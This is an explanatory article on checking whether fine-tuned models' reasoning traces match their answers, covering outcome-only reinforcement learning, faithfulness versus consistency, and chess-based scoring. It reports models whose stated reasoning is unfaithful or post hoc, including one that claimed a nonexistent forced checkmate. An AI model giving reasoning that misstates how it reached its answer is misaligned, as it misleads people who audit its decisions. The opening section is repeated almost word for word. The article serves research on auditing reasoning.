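# Measuring whether a fine-tuned model's stated reasoning matches its answers

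## What is being compared when reasoning is checked against an answer?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer, presented as its reasoning. The model generates both the trace and the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on all the text so far. Tags usually separate the two parts. DeepSeek's model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout for chess. The model receives a position, discusses a few candidate moves with an estimated win rate for each, and then names one move as its answer.

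People read a model's reasoning traces to debug it or audit its decisions, which assumes at least that each trace matches its answer. Fine-tuning can improve the answers while making them match the traces less often, because of what each kind of training rewards.

### How training acts on the trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example questions and responses, making each successive token of the response more probable. If the response contains a trace, the model learns to imitate the trace along with the answer. Kim and colleagues used templates to build 10,000 such examples from chess positions that the engine Stockfish had already analysed, mainly to teach the model a fixed format from which a program could extract each claim. SFT acts on every token of the trace, but it trains the model to imitate the examples, and a model can reproduce their format perfectly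 while filling it with wrong numbers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from examples, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning in the trace. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for using the required tags. It left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

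The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ outputs (16 in the case of R1-Zero). A program scores each output, and the algorithm turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into "advantages" by comparing each with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

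With four outputs, two right and two wrong, the scores 1, 1, 0, 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

Under outcome-only scoring, every token in an output, including the trace, receives the same advantage. If one of the two correct outputs contains a false step, that step gets +1, just like the sound steps around it. If a flawless trace is followed by a wrong answer, every token in the trace gets −1. If all four outputs reach the right answer, all four advantages are zero, however much the traces differ in quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that outcome rewards do not identify the step that caused success or failure.

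Calling the trace "unconstrained" is therefore slightly inaccurate. The update does affect the trace's tokens, and GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which keeps the prose close to its earlier form. But that penalty measures similarity to earlier output, not truth or agreement with the answer, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. A bad reasoning habit that doesn't harm the answer can therefore survive training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), a later DeepSeek team, conceded in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or "fortunate errors".

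The problem comes from the reward, not from GRPO itself. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, which is called process supervision. However, most practice does not score individual steps. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a series of refinements to GRPO and notes that they still rely primarily on the final outcome.

### Five properties

"Good reasoning" can mean at least five different things here, and a simple arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish them. If pens cost 3 euros each and notebooks cost 5 euros each, how much do four pens and two notebooks cost? The correct answer is 22 euros.

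*Answer correctness* is whether the final answer is right, regardless of the trace. *Validity* is whether the steps in the trace are correct and follow from one another. *Consistency* is whether the answer matches the conclusion stated or implied in the trace. Anyone who can solve the problem can judge all three from the text alone.

| Case | Trace | Answer | Correct | Valid | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
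| Sound | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | 22 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carried error | 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 5 = 10; 14 + 10 = 24 | 24 | no | no | yes |
| Cancelling errors | 4 × 3 = 13; 2 × 5 = 9; 13 + 9 = 22 | 22 | yes | no | yes |
| Slip at the end | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | 24 | no | yes | no |
| Answer against the trace | 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 5 = 10; 14 + 10 = 24 | 22 | yes | no | no |

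An outcome-only reward gives full credit for a correct answer whether the reasoning is sound, contains errors that cancel out, or contradicts the answer. It gives no credit when the reasoning is correct but the model slips in stating the final answer. When an error in the reasoning carries through to the answer, the answer is wrong but fully consistent with the reasoning.

These three properties are not fully independent. A complete and valid trace ends at the right total, so any answer that agrees with it is also right. If a correct answer contradicts its trace, the trace must contain a mistake or a gap. When training raises accuracy but lowers consistency, some of the new disagreements may be cases where the trace was flawed but the model still answered correctly.

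Validity also comes in degrees. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of it. The step validity rate averages the share of steps that pass a check, while the verified solution rate counts only traces in which every step passes. The carried error has a step validity rate of two thirds, and the cancelling errors have a rate of only one third, although they produce the right answer. Both have a verified solution rate of zero. The paper's verbal definition of validity also requires valid steps to agree with the final conclusion, which makes part of consistency a condition of validity. The slip at the end is a reason to measure validity and consistency separately.

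*Dependence* is whether changing the trace changes the model's answer, which can't be determined just by reading the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the trace does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first. One of their tests plants a mistake in the trace, lets the model continue from there, and records whether the answer changes. In one example, 30 per cent of an imaginary population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the experimenters changed the 24 per cent in the trace to 20, the model reached 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and wrongly chose 4.67 per cent.

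Two models could write out the same sound version of the shopping sum, yet respond differently when someone changes the 12 to a 14 and lets each continue. One answers 24, while the other, which was trained on this same sum, still answers 22. The second model's original trace was correct, valid and consistent, but its answer didn't depend on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "causal importance" for this dependence. It describes this case and the reverse, in which the answer depends on steps too vague or incomplete for an outsider to check.

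*Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with dependence, and some labels in the literature add to the confusion. For example, Nwadike and colleagues define an "intervention faithfulness rate" as the share of targeted edits to a trace that change the answer in the expected way, which is a measure of dependence by the definitions used here.

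Dependence and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Suppose the shopping question comes with a note reading "answer: 22". The model writes steps that lead to 22 and then copies its answer from the last line. Editing that line would change the answer, so the answer depends on the trace, but the trace omits the note that determined it. Alternatively, a model might work out 12 + 10 internally as it processes the question and then write down those same steps. Editing them has no effect on the answer, but they describe the process accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled ("post-hoc" reasoning) may still be faithful, though there is no strong reason to expect it. Faithful reasoning can also be invalid. If a model really did multiply four by three and get 14, a trace that carries this error forward is still faithful.

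### Plausible and faithful explanations

The usual definition of faithfulness predates today's reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about explanations of language-processing systems in general, many of them heat-maps showing which words had influenced a prediction. They separated two qualities that they thought researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They warn of a judge who sees a system's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the system's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge becomes more confident without learning how the system made its forecast.

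Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Partly for this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation, and people who don't understand it can only report whether the explanation looks right. They exclude human-supplied correct answers for a related reason, which is that a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

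Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn". Any explanation compresses the process it describes, so counter-examples will always turn up. The two researchers therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. This limit applies with some force to written traces, which put a very large computation into a few sentences.

I think consistency belongs with plausibility in one respect, because a trace that leads smoothly to the answer looks more convincing whether or not it helped produce that answer.

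## What is being compared when reasoning is checked against an answer?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer, presented as its reasoning. The model generates both the trace and the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Tags usually separate them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had its model put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar layout for chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Their model receives a position, discusses a few candidate moves with an estimated win rate for each, and then names one move as its answer.

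People read traces to debug a model or audit its decisions, which assumes at least that the trace matches the answer. Fine-tuning can end that match even as it improves the answers, because of what each kind of training rewards.

### How training acts on the trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example questions and responses. It adjusts the model to make each successive token of the example response more probable, so if the response contains a reasoning trace, the model learns to imitate the trace along with the answer. Kim and colleagues used templates to build 10,000 such examples from chess positions that the engine Stockfish had already analysed, mainly to teach a fixed format from which a program could extract each claim. SFT acts on every token of the trace, but it trains the model to resemble the examples, and a model can reproduce the format perfectly while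 filling it with wrong numbers.

Reinforcement learning works without example responses. The model writes its own, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final answer and its format, not on anything in the trace. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for using the required tags. It did not constrain the content of the reasoning because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

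The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ outputs (16 in the case of R1-Zero). A program scores each output, and the algorithm turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into "advantages" by comparing each with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

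If two of four outputs are right, the scores 1, 1, 0, 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those marked correct and less likely to produce answers like the others.

Under outcome-only scoring, every token in an output receives the same advantage, including the tokens in the trace. If one of the two correct outputs contains a false step, that step gets +1, just like the sound steps around it. If a flawless trace is followed by a wrong answer, every token gets −1. If all four outputs reach the right answer, they all receive the same advantage, however much their traces differ in quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states that outcome rewards do not identify the step that caused success or failure.

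Calling the trace "unconstrained" is slightly inaccurate, because the update does act on its tokens, and GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which keeps the prose near its earlier form. But that penalty measures similarity to earlier output, not truth or agreement with the answer, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. A bad reasoning habit can therefore survive training if it doesn't harm the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a later DeepSeek team, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), conceded that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or "fortunate errors".

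The gap comes from the choice of reward and is not inherent to GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process supervision, which scores each reasoning step separately. Most practice does not use process supervision, however. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a series of refinements to GRPO and notes that they still rely primarily on the final outcome.

### Five properties

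"Good reasoning" can mean at least five different things, and a simple arithmetic problem can show the differences. If pens cost 3 euros each and notebooks cost 5, then four pens and two notebooks cost 22 euros.

*Answer correctness* is whether the final answer is right, regardless of the trace. *Validity* is whether the steps in the trace are correct and follow from one another. *Consistency* is whether the final answer matches the conclusion stated or implied in the trace. Anyone who can solve the problem can judge all three from the text alone.

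| Case | Trace | Answer | Correct | Valid | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | 22 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carried error | 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 5 = 10; 14 + 10 = 24 | 24 | no | no | yes |
| Cancelling errors | 4 × 3 = 13; 2 × 5 = 9; 13 + 9 = 22 | 22 | yes | no | yes |
| Slip at the end | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | 24 | no | yes | no |
| Answer against the trace | 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 5 = 10; 14 + 10 = 24 | 22 | yes | no | no |

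An outcome-only reward gives full marks to a correct answer whether the reasoning behind it is sound, contains errors that cancel out, or contradicts the answer. It gives no marks when correct reasoning is followed by a slip in the final answer, or when an error in the reasoning carries through to the answer, even though the reasoning and answer are consistent in the second case.

These three properties partly depend on each other. A complete and valid trace ends at the right total, so an answer that agrees with it must also be right. If a correct answer contradicts its trace, the trace must therefore contain a mistake or a gap. If training raises accuracy and lowers consistency, any correct answer that disagrees with its trace is a case where the model succeeded despite a flawed or incomplete trace.

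Validity also comes in degrees. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass a check, while the verified solution rate counts only traces in which every step passes. The carried error scores two thirds on the step validity rate and the cancelling errors only one third, although the cancelling errors produce the right answer. Neither trace counts as a verified solution. The paper's verbal definition of validity also requires valid steps to agree with the final conclusion, which makes part of consistency a condition of validity. The slip at the end is a reason to keep validity and consistency separate.

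*Dependence* is whether changing the trace changes the model's answer, which reading the trace cannot show. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the trace does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first. In one of their tests, they add a mistake to the trace, let the model continue from there, and record whether the answer changes. In one example, 30 per cent of an imaginary population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and chose 7.2 per cent. Changing the 24 per cent to 20 in the trace led the model to calculate 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and then wrongly choose 4.67 per cent.

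Suppose two models write out the same sound version of the shopping sum. Someone changes the 12 to a 14 and lets each model continue. One answers 24. The other, which saw this sum in training, still answers 22, so its answer didn't depend on its trace, even though the original trace was valid and consistent with that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), which calls this kind of dependence causal importance, describes this possibility and the reverse, in which the answer depends on steps too vague or incomplete for an outsider to check.

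*Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with dependence, and some labels in the literature add to the confusion. For example, Nwadike and colleagues define an "intervention faithfulness rate" as the share of targeted edits to a trace that change the answer in the expected way, which directly measures dependence.

Dependence and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Suppose the shopping question comes with a note that reads "answer: 22". The model writes steps that lead to 22, then copies its answer from the last line. Editing that line would change the answer, so the answer depends on the trace, but the trace omits the note that determined it. Alternatively, a model might work out 12 + 10 internally as it processes the question and then write down those same steps. Editing them has no effect on the answer, but they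 describe the process accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept that "post-hoc" reasoning, which a model produces once the conclusion is inevitable, may still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it. Faithful reasoning can also be invalid. If a model really did multiply four by three and get 14, a trace that carries the error forward is a faithful record of a bad calculation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

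The usual definition of faithfulness predates today's reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discussed explanations of language-processing systems in general, including heat-maps of the words that supposedly influenced a prediction. They distinguished two qualities that they thought researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They warn of a judge who sees a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the system's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it makes the judge more confident without providing any information about those reasons.

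Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system whose explanations help users but have nothing to do with how it reached its output. It highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would find the explanations for correct predictions more convincing. They conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report whether the explanation looks right. A reasoning trace that leads smoothly to its answer will look right to such readers whether or not it helped produce that answer.

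They consider perfect faithfulness a "unicorn". Any explanation loses information about the process it describes, so counter-examples will always turn up. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Their point applies fairly strongly to written traces, which compress a very large computation into a few sentences.

Santano (2026) observes in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* that an auditor can establish consistency from a transcript alone, whereas testing faithfulness requires altering the input or the trace and running the model again, which is impossible for a transcript already on file. Santano counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer. The answer need not be correct, and the model may hedge or weigh several options before settling on one. A consistent transcript may still contain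 reasoning that is entirely post hoc.

Even this modest check needs a reasoning trace. In Santano's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and GPT-5.4, on its default settings, returned no reasoning and was dropped from the study. With a summary, an apparent mismatch between reasoning and answer may come from the summarising rather than the model's reasoning.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most tests that edit a model's input or trace only compare one output with another, without examining the internal process. If they are right, planting a mistake in a trace can show that the answer depends on the trace, but faithfulness still has to be inferred from that dependence. They call what such tests measure "self-consistency", which adds to the existing confusion over terms.

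### Other meanings of "consistency"

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research and finds no commonly agreed definition of "consistency". Much of the work it covers concerns agreement among answers. Researchers either paraphrase a question and compare the responses, or ask the model the same question several times. Neither method requires reasoning traces.

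"Self-consistency" most often refers to a method for getting better answers, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes many traces for one question, each with its own answer, and the most common answer is chosen. DeepSeek used this kind of vote to raise R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

Both senses can give the opposite result from a check of whether each trace matches its answer. Suppose a model works out the shopping sum ten times, and each time its trace ends in 24 but it answers 22. Its answers agree perfectly and 22 wins the majority vote, yet no trace matches its answer. If the model instead reached ten different totals and reported each one accurately, every trace would match its answer, but the vote would have no winner.

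Authors do not always say which sense they mean. Kim and colleagues say their chess measure, which compares the preferred move with the win rates in the trace, measures "self-consistency", though it involves neither resampling nor voting. Novikova and colleagues also use that word at one point for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. The "language consistency" reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it because its model kept mixing English and Chinese.

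## How is a reasoning trace scored in chess move prediction?

Kim and colleagues give each reasoning trace several scores. One is a consistency measure, which a program can compute without anyone interpreting the prose. The others compare statements in the trace with the rules of chess or with the output of a chess engine, a program that searches for the best move.

### Why chess suits the purpose

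A short program can check some statements about a chess position from the rules alone, such as whether a move is legal, captures a piece, or gives check by attacking the enemy king. Other statements, such as who stands better and by how much, depend on how the rest of the game would go, so researchers use an engine to check them. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) chose chess for *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* partly because engines provide "an efficient oracle" for checking moves. Kim and colleagues use Stockfish, whose developers write in its documentation that the gap between it and human players is now almost too large to measure.

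A program can also check a chess trace one step at a time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that evaluations of language models usually show only whether the final answer was right, whereas a chess engine can verify each move. Their models reason only in moves, without words or percentages. A program could check these lines of play, but they include no win rates to compare with the engine's. Kim and colleagues need traces that contain more explicit claims.

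Chess is also hard enough for small language models that their traces contain plenty of mistakes to count. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), six open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters all scored 0 per cent when given a position and up to five legal moves and asked for the resulting position.

Stockfish is a very strong reference, but its scores are estimates and therefore less certain than the rules of chess. It explores sequences of moves by both sides, scores the positions at the end, and works back to the line in which both sides play their best moves, called the principal variation. Search depth is measured in half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), but a search to depth 30 does not cover everything that could happen in 30 half-moves. Stockfish discards more than 90 per cent of the possible moves as it searches, and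 according to its documentation it can miss short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find.

### A format that a program can read

Kim and colleagues take the positions for their 10,000 SFT examples from a database run by the chess website Lichess. In July 2026, the database held almost 395 million positions with evaluations from the Stockfish engine. For each position, the template covers the engine's top three moves. It shows whether each move is a capture, a check or a checkmate, followed by a likely continuation, the size of the advantage in pawns and a win rate. The last sentence gives the best move and repeats its win rate.

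The paper prints a sample in which Black considers the move Rxf4. In standard chess notation, R stands for rook, x for a capture and f4 for the destination square, and a plus sign at the end means check. Each sentence of the sample contains a claim that a program can find and test:

| Wording in the sample | Type of claim | What the program compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| "consider Rxf4" | candidate move | the engine's top moves |
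| "captures the pawn on f4" | capture | the rules and the board |
| a line beginning Rxf4, Qxf4 | continuation | the engine's principal variation |
| "about +3.20 pawns" | advantage | the engine's score |
| "win rate is about 87.03%" | win rate | the engine's score, converted to a percentage |
| "the best move is Rxf4+" | conclusion | the highest win rate in the trace |

The format comes from these examples, not from the prompt. Kim and colleagues used Hwang and colleagues' prompt, which gives the board as a line of text and lists the legal moves, and added a short reminder of the rules. They ask the model to compare the key candidate moves, consider the opponent's likely response and justify its choice, but the prompt does not mention win rates.

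After SFT, the program extracts the claims by pattern matching. It can look for a fixed phrase such as "win rate is about" and read the number that follows. Kim and colleagues prefer this to an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) because they consider the judge expensive and noisy. Pattern matching still needs some care. For instance, the sample trace writes the same move as both "Rxf4" and "Rxf4+", which a literal comparison would treat as different moves.

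If a trace analyses the same move more than once, only the first analysis counts. Otherwise a model could improve its average by repeating a move it had evaluated well. A missing claim counts as a worst-case error, so averages can combine wrong numbers with missing ones.

The template-based scores can be computed only for models that have learned the template. Kim and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning without the SFT stage. Those models wrote free-form reasoning, so the researchers had to use LLM judges to assess it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) instead applies behavioural and token-level tests to chess explanations.

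### Turning centipawns into a win rate

Engines report an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kim and colleagues convert this score, $cp$, into a percentage with a formula from Lichess:

$$\text{win rate} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \, cp}} - 1\right)$$

The expression simplifies to $100 / (1 + e^{-0.00368208 \, cp})$. A level position gives a win rate of 50 per cent, an advantage of one pawn gives about 59, and an advantage of three pawns gives about 75. Lichess prefers this measure to raw centipawns for human readers because the curve flattens at both ends. A mistake that loses 300 centipawns in a level position lowers the win rate from 50 to about 25 per cent, but the same mistake by a player who is nine pawns ahead lowers it only from about 96 to 90.

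In the paper's sample trace, the stated win rate does not match the one the formula gives for the stated pawn advantage. An advantage of +3.20 pawns is 320 centipawns, so the exponent is −1.178 and the win rate is 100 / 1.308, or about 76.5 per cent. The trace gives 87.03 per cent, which would require an advantage of about +5.17 pawns. If Stockfish did score the move at +3.20, the pawn claim is exact and the win-rate claim is more than ten points too high. The error may be confined to the printed example. If the training examples contained similar pairs, though, SFT would have taught the model to write two conflicting estimates of the same thing. Logic consistency would not detect this, because it uses only the win rates.

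The percentage also depends on whose games the formula describes. Lichess fitted its curve to real games and uses games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark. Stockfish's developers use a different scale, based on games the engine plays against itself. On that scale, a one-pawn advantage means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a score of zero means an almost certain draw. A model could therefore give a sensible estimate on one scale and lose marks on the other. The choice of curve affects the size of the errors but not which move the engine ranks first, since a higher centipawn score always gives a higher win rate.

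The engine's own estimates can also vary by several points. A sample record on the Lichess database page contains three analyses of one position, all of which evaluate the same bishop move:

| Search depth | Score in centipawns | Win rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 311 | 75.9% |
| 34 | 292 | 74.6% |
| 31 | 186 | 66.5% |

The deepest and shallowest analyses differ by more than nine percentage points. Their best moves also differ, because the shallowest analysis scores a pawn push highest, by 190 centipawns to 186. The analyses in the record ran in users' browsers, and only the shallowest of the three lists the three candidate moves that Kim and colleagues' template requires. According to Stockfish's documentation, asking for several moves at once weakens the engine's choice of the best one because the engine has to divide its effort.

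A single record cannot show how common such differences are. Kim and colleagues also avoid some of the problem in their tests by running Stockfish themselves to depth 30 on positions from Lichess puzzles. Lichess selects puzzles in which any move other than the solution would considerably worsen the player's position, except that a puzzle may have several moves that give immediate checkmate. The best move should therefore be fairly certain. The exact percentages are less certain, and I would not give much weight to a difference of one or two points on a single position.

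### What each measure compares

Of the seven measures below, only logic consistency uses the model's answer. The other six scores would stay the same if the model changed every move but kept the same traces.

| Measure | Trace compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logic consistency | the answer | share of positions where the chosen move has the highest win rate in the trace |
| Win-rate error | the engine | average gap between claimed and engine win rates |
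| Principal-variation overlap | the engine | share of predicted continuation moves that match the engine's |
| Candidate coverage | the engine | share of the engine's top moves that the trace considers |
| Capture accuracy | the rules and the board | share of captures with the right piece and square |
| Check accuracy | the rules and the board | share of checking moves that the trace identifies as checks |
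| Distinct candidates | nothing outside the trace | average number of different moves considered |

*Logic consistency* has a simple formula. For position $i$, let $C_i$ be the set of distinct candidate moves in the trace, $\hat{w}_i(m)$ the win rate that the trace gives to move $m$, and $a_i$ the move that the model chooses. Over $N$ positions,

$$\text{logic consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i = \arg\max_{m \in C_i} \hat{w}_i(m)\right]$$

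The bracket equals 1 if the chosen move is the candidate with the highest claimed win rate and 0 otherwise. The formula uses no engine values. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning "unfaithful" when it is inconsistent with the chosen move, but here that counts as a failure of consistency.

The definition of $a_i$ is somewhat ambiguous because the template puts a move in both the closing sentence of the trace and the answer tags, and a model could write a different move in each. Kim and colleagues define the measure once by the "concluded best move" and once by the model's "final move selection". If the program takes $a_i$ from the closing sentence, it tests only whether the trace agrees with itself, and a model could pass and then answer with a different move. When discussing their results, they describe a low score as a contradiction between the win rates and the model's predictions,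 which implies that the program takes $a_i$ from the answer.

*Win-rate error* does need the engine's value, $w_i(m)$. For one position it is the mean absolute difference

$$\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{m \in C_i} \left|\hat{w}_i(m) - w_i(m)\right|$$

and the reported figure is an average over the test set. It covers the candidates for which an engine value exists. Kim and colleagues usually print it as a fraction, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

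*Principal-variation overlap* measures how closely the continuation predicted in the trace matches the engine's. In the Lichess record above, the engine's line is the bishop move, a pawn advance, the capture of a rook and a recapture. If a trace gave the same first three moves but a different fourth, its overlap over those four moves would be 0.75. A different move counts as a miss even if it is just as good as the engine's.

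*Candidate coverage* and the *number of distinct candidates* both describe how broad the search in a trace is, but a higher count doesn't always mean more coverage. A trace with five poor moves as candidates has a high count but no coverage. If the only candidate is the engine's top move, the trace has some coverage despite a count of one, but it doesn't compare that move with any alternative.

*Capture accuracy* requires the right type of piece and the right square, so a trace that correctly says a move is a capture but names a bishop instead of a knight gets no credit. *Check accuracy* requires only a yes or no. Kim and colleagues compute it over moves that do give check. On that description, a trace that called every move a check would score 100 per cent.

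The scoring program also records errors in the pawn scores and in claims of forced checkmate. Separate measures compare only the model's answer, not its trace, with the engine. The main one is top-1 accuracy, the share of positions in which the model finds the best move. The test positions have 27 legal moves on average, so random guessing would rarely succeed.

### Scoring one position by hand

Suppose a trace lists three moves, A, B and C, with win rates of 62, 55 and 48 per cent, and the model then plays B. Stockfish's scores for the same moves convert to win rates of 70, 52 and 50 per cent.

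| Move | Claimed win rate | Engine win rate | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| B (played) | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| C | 48 | 50 | 2 |

The trace gives A the highest win rate, but the model played a different move, so consistency for this position is 0. The differences add up to 13, which makes the win-rate error 13 / 3, or about 4.3 percentage points. The trace's estimates are close to the engine's and rank the three moves correctly. The model's mistake was not playing the move its trace ranked first, which lowered its win rate by 18 points according to the engine. If it had played A, consistency would have been 1 and the win-rate error would still have been 4.3.

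Now suppose the trace gives A 20 per cent, B 95 and C 35, and the model again plays B, the same inferior move. Consistency is 1, because B has the highest claimed win rate. The differences from the engine are 50, 43 and 15 points, so the win-rate error is 36. Anyone who looked only at consistency would prefer this trace, although its account of the position is badly wrong.

A trace with a fairly low win-rate error can also lead to a poor recommendation. If the trace gave the moves 60, 61 and 50 per cent, the error would be only 6.3 points, but B would rank just above A. The model could then play B, fully consistent with its trace, and still lose the same 18 points.

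Coverage can be poor even when both of these scores are good. Suppose the trace never mentions move D, which has a 65 per cent win rate. The engine's top three moves are then A, D and B, so a trace that considers A, B and C covers only two of them.

### What the consistency rule leaves out

Kim and colleagues describe a real trace with the same weakness as the invented one in which B had 95 per cent. One of their models, trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on accuracy alone, chose a rook check and wrote that it forced checkmate in ten moves, with a win rate of over 99.99 per cent. No such checkmate existed, and a different rook move was stronger. The choice was still consistent if no other candidate in the trace had a higher win rate.

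The rule also treats small and large differences in rating alike. A model that plays a move it rated at 61.9 per cent over one it rated at 62.0 per cent fails, just like a model that plays a 10 per cent move over a 90 per cent one. The first case is hardly a contradiction, since Stockfish's estimates can differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. A tolerance would fix this, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

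The number of candidate moves in a trace also affects how often the model is consistent by chance. If a trace considers only one move and the model plays it, the result is consistent by definition. With three candidates, a model that picked one of them at random would be consistent about a third of the time. A consistency score is therefore easier to interpret when reported with the number of distinct candidates.

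The rule uses only the win rates from the trace. Consistency is 1 if the chosen move has the highest win rate, even if the trace misidentifies a capture, predicts an impossible continuation or gives that move the worst pawn score of the three.

Finally, a player can have a good reason to choose a move with a lower win rate. Lichess notes that Stockfish can judge whether a move is sound but not how difficult it is to find. A player who is short of time might reasonably prefer a simple endgame with an 80 per cent win rate to an attack with an 84 per cent win rate that depends on several precise moves. If a trace explained this and the model played the simpler move, the reasoning and the answer would agree, but the position would score 0 under the rule.

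This objection is weaker against the templated traces than against chess reasoning in general. The task is to find the engine's best move, and the template doesn't allow for practical considerations. Its closing sentence gives the win rate as the only explicit reason for the move. A model that writes in this format and plays a move with a clearly lower win rate contradicts the one reason it was trained to give.

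## What happens to the match between reasoning and move after fine-tuning?

Two teams have compared chess models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only their answers. In both experiments the models played much better afterwards. Kim and colleagues found that the reasoning trace matched the move less often after training in all four of their models. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the result depended on the earlier training. A model first trained on single best moves ended up writing traces that had little to do with its moves, while a model first trained on lines of several moves wrote traces that still mostly matched its moves.

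### Training on the move alone

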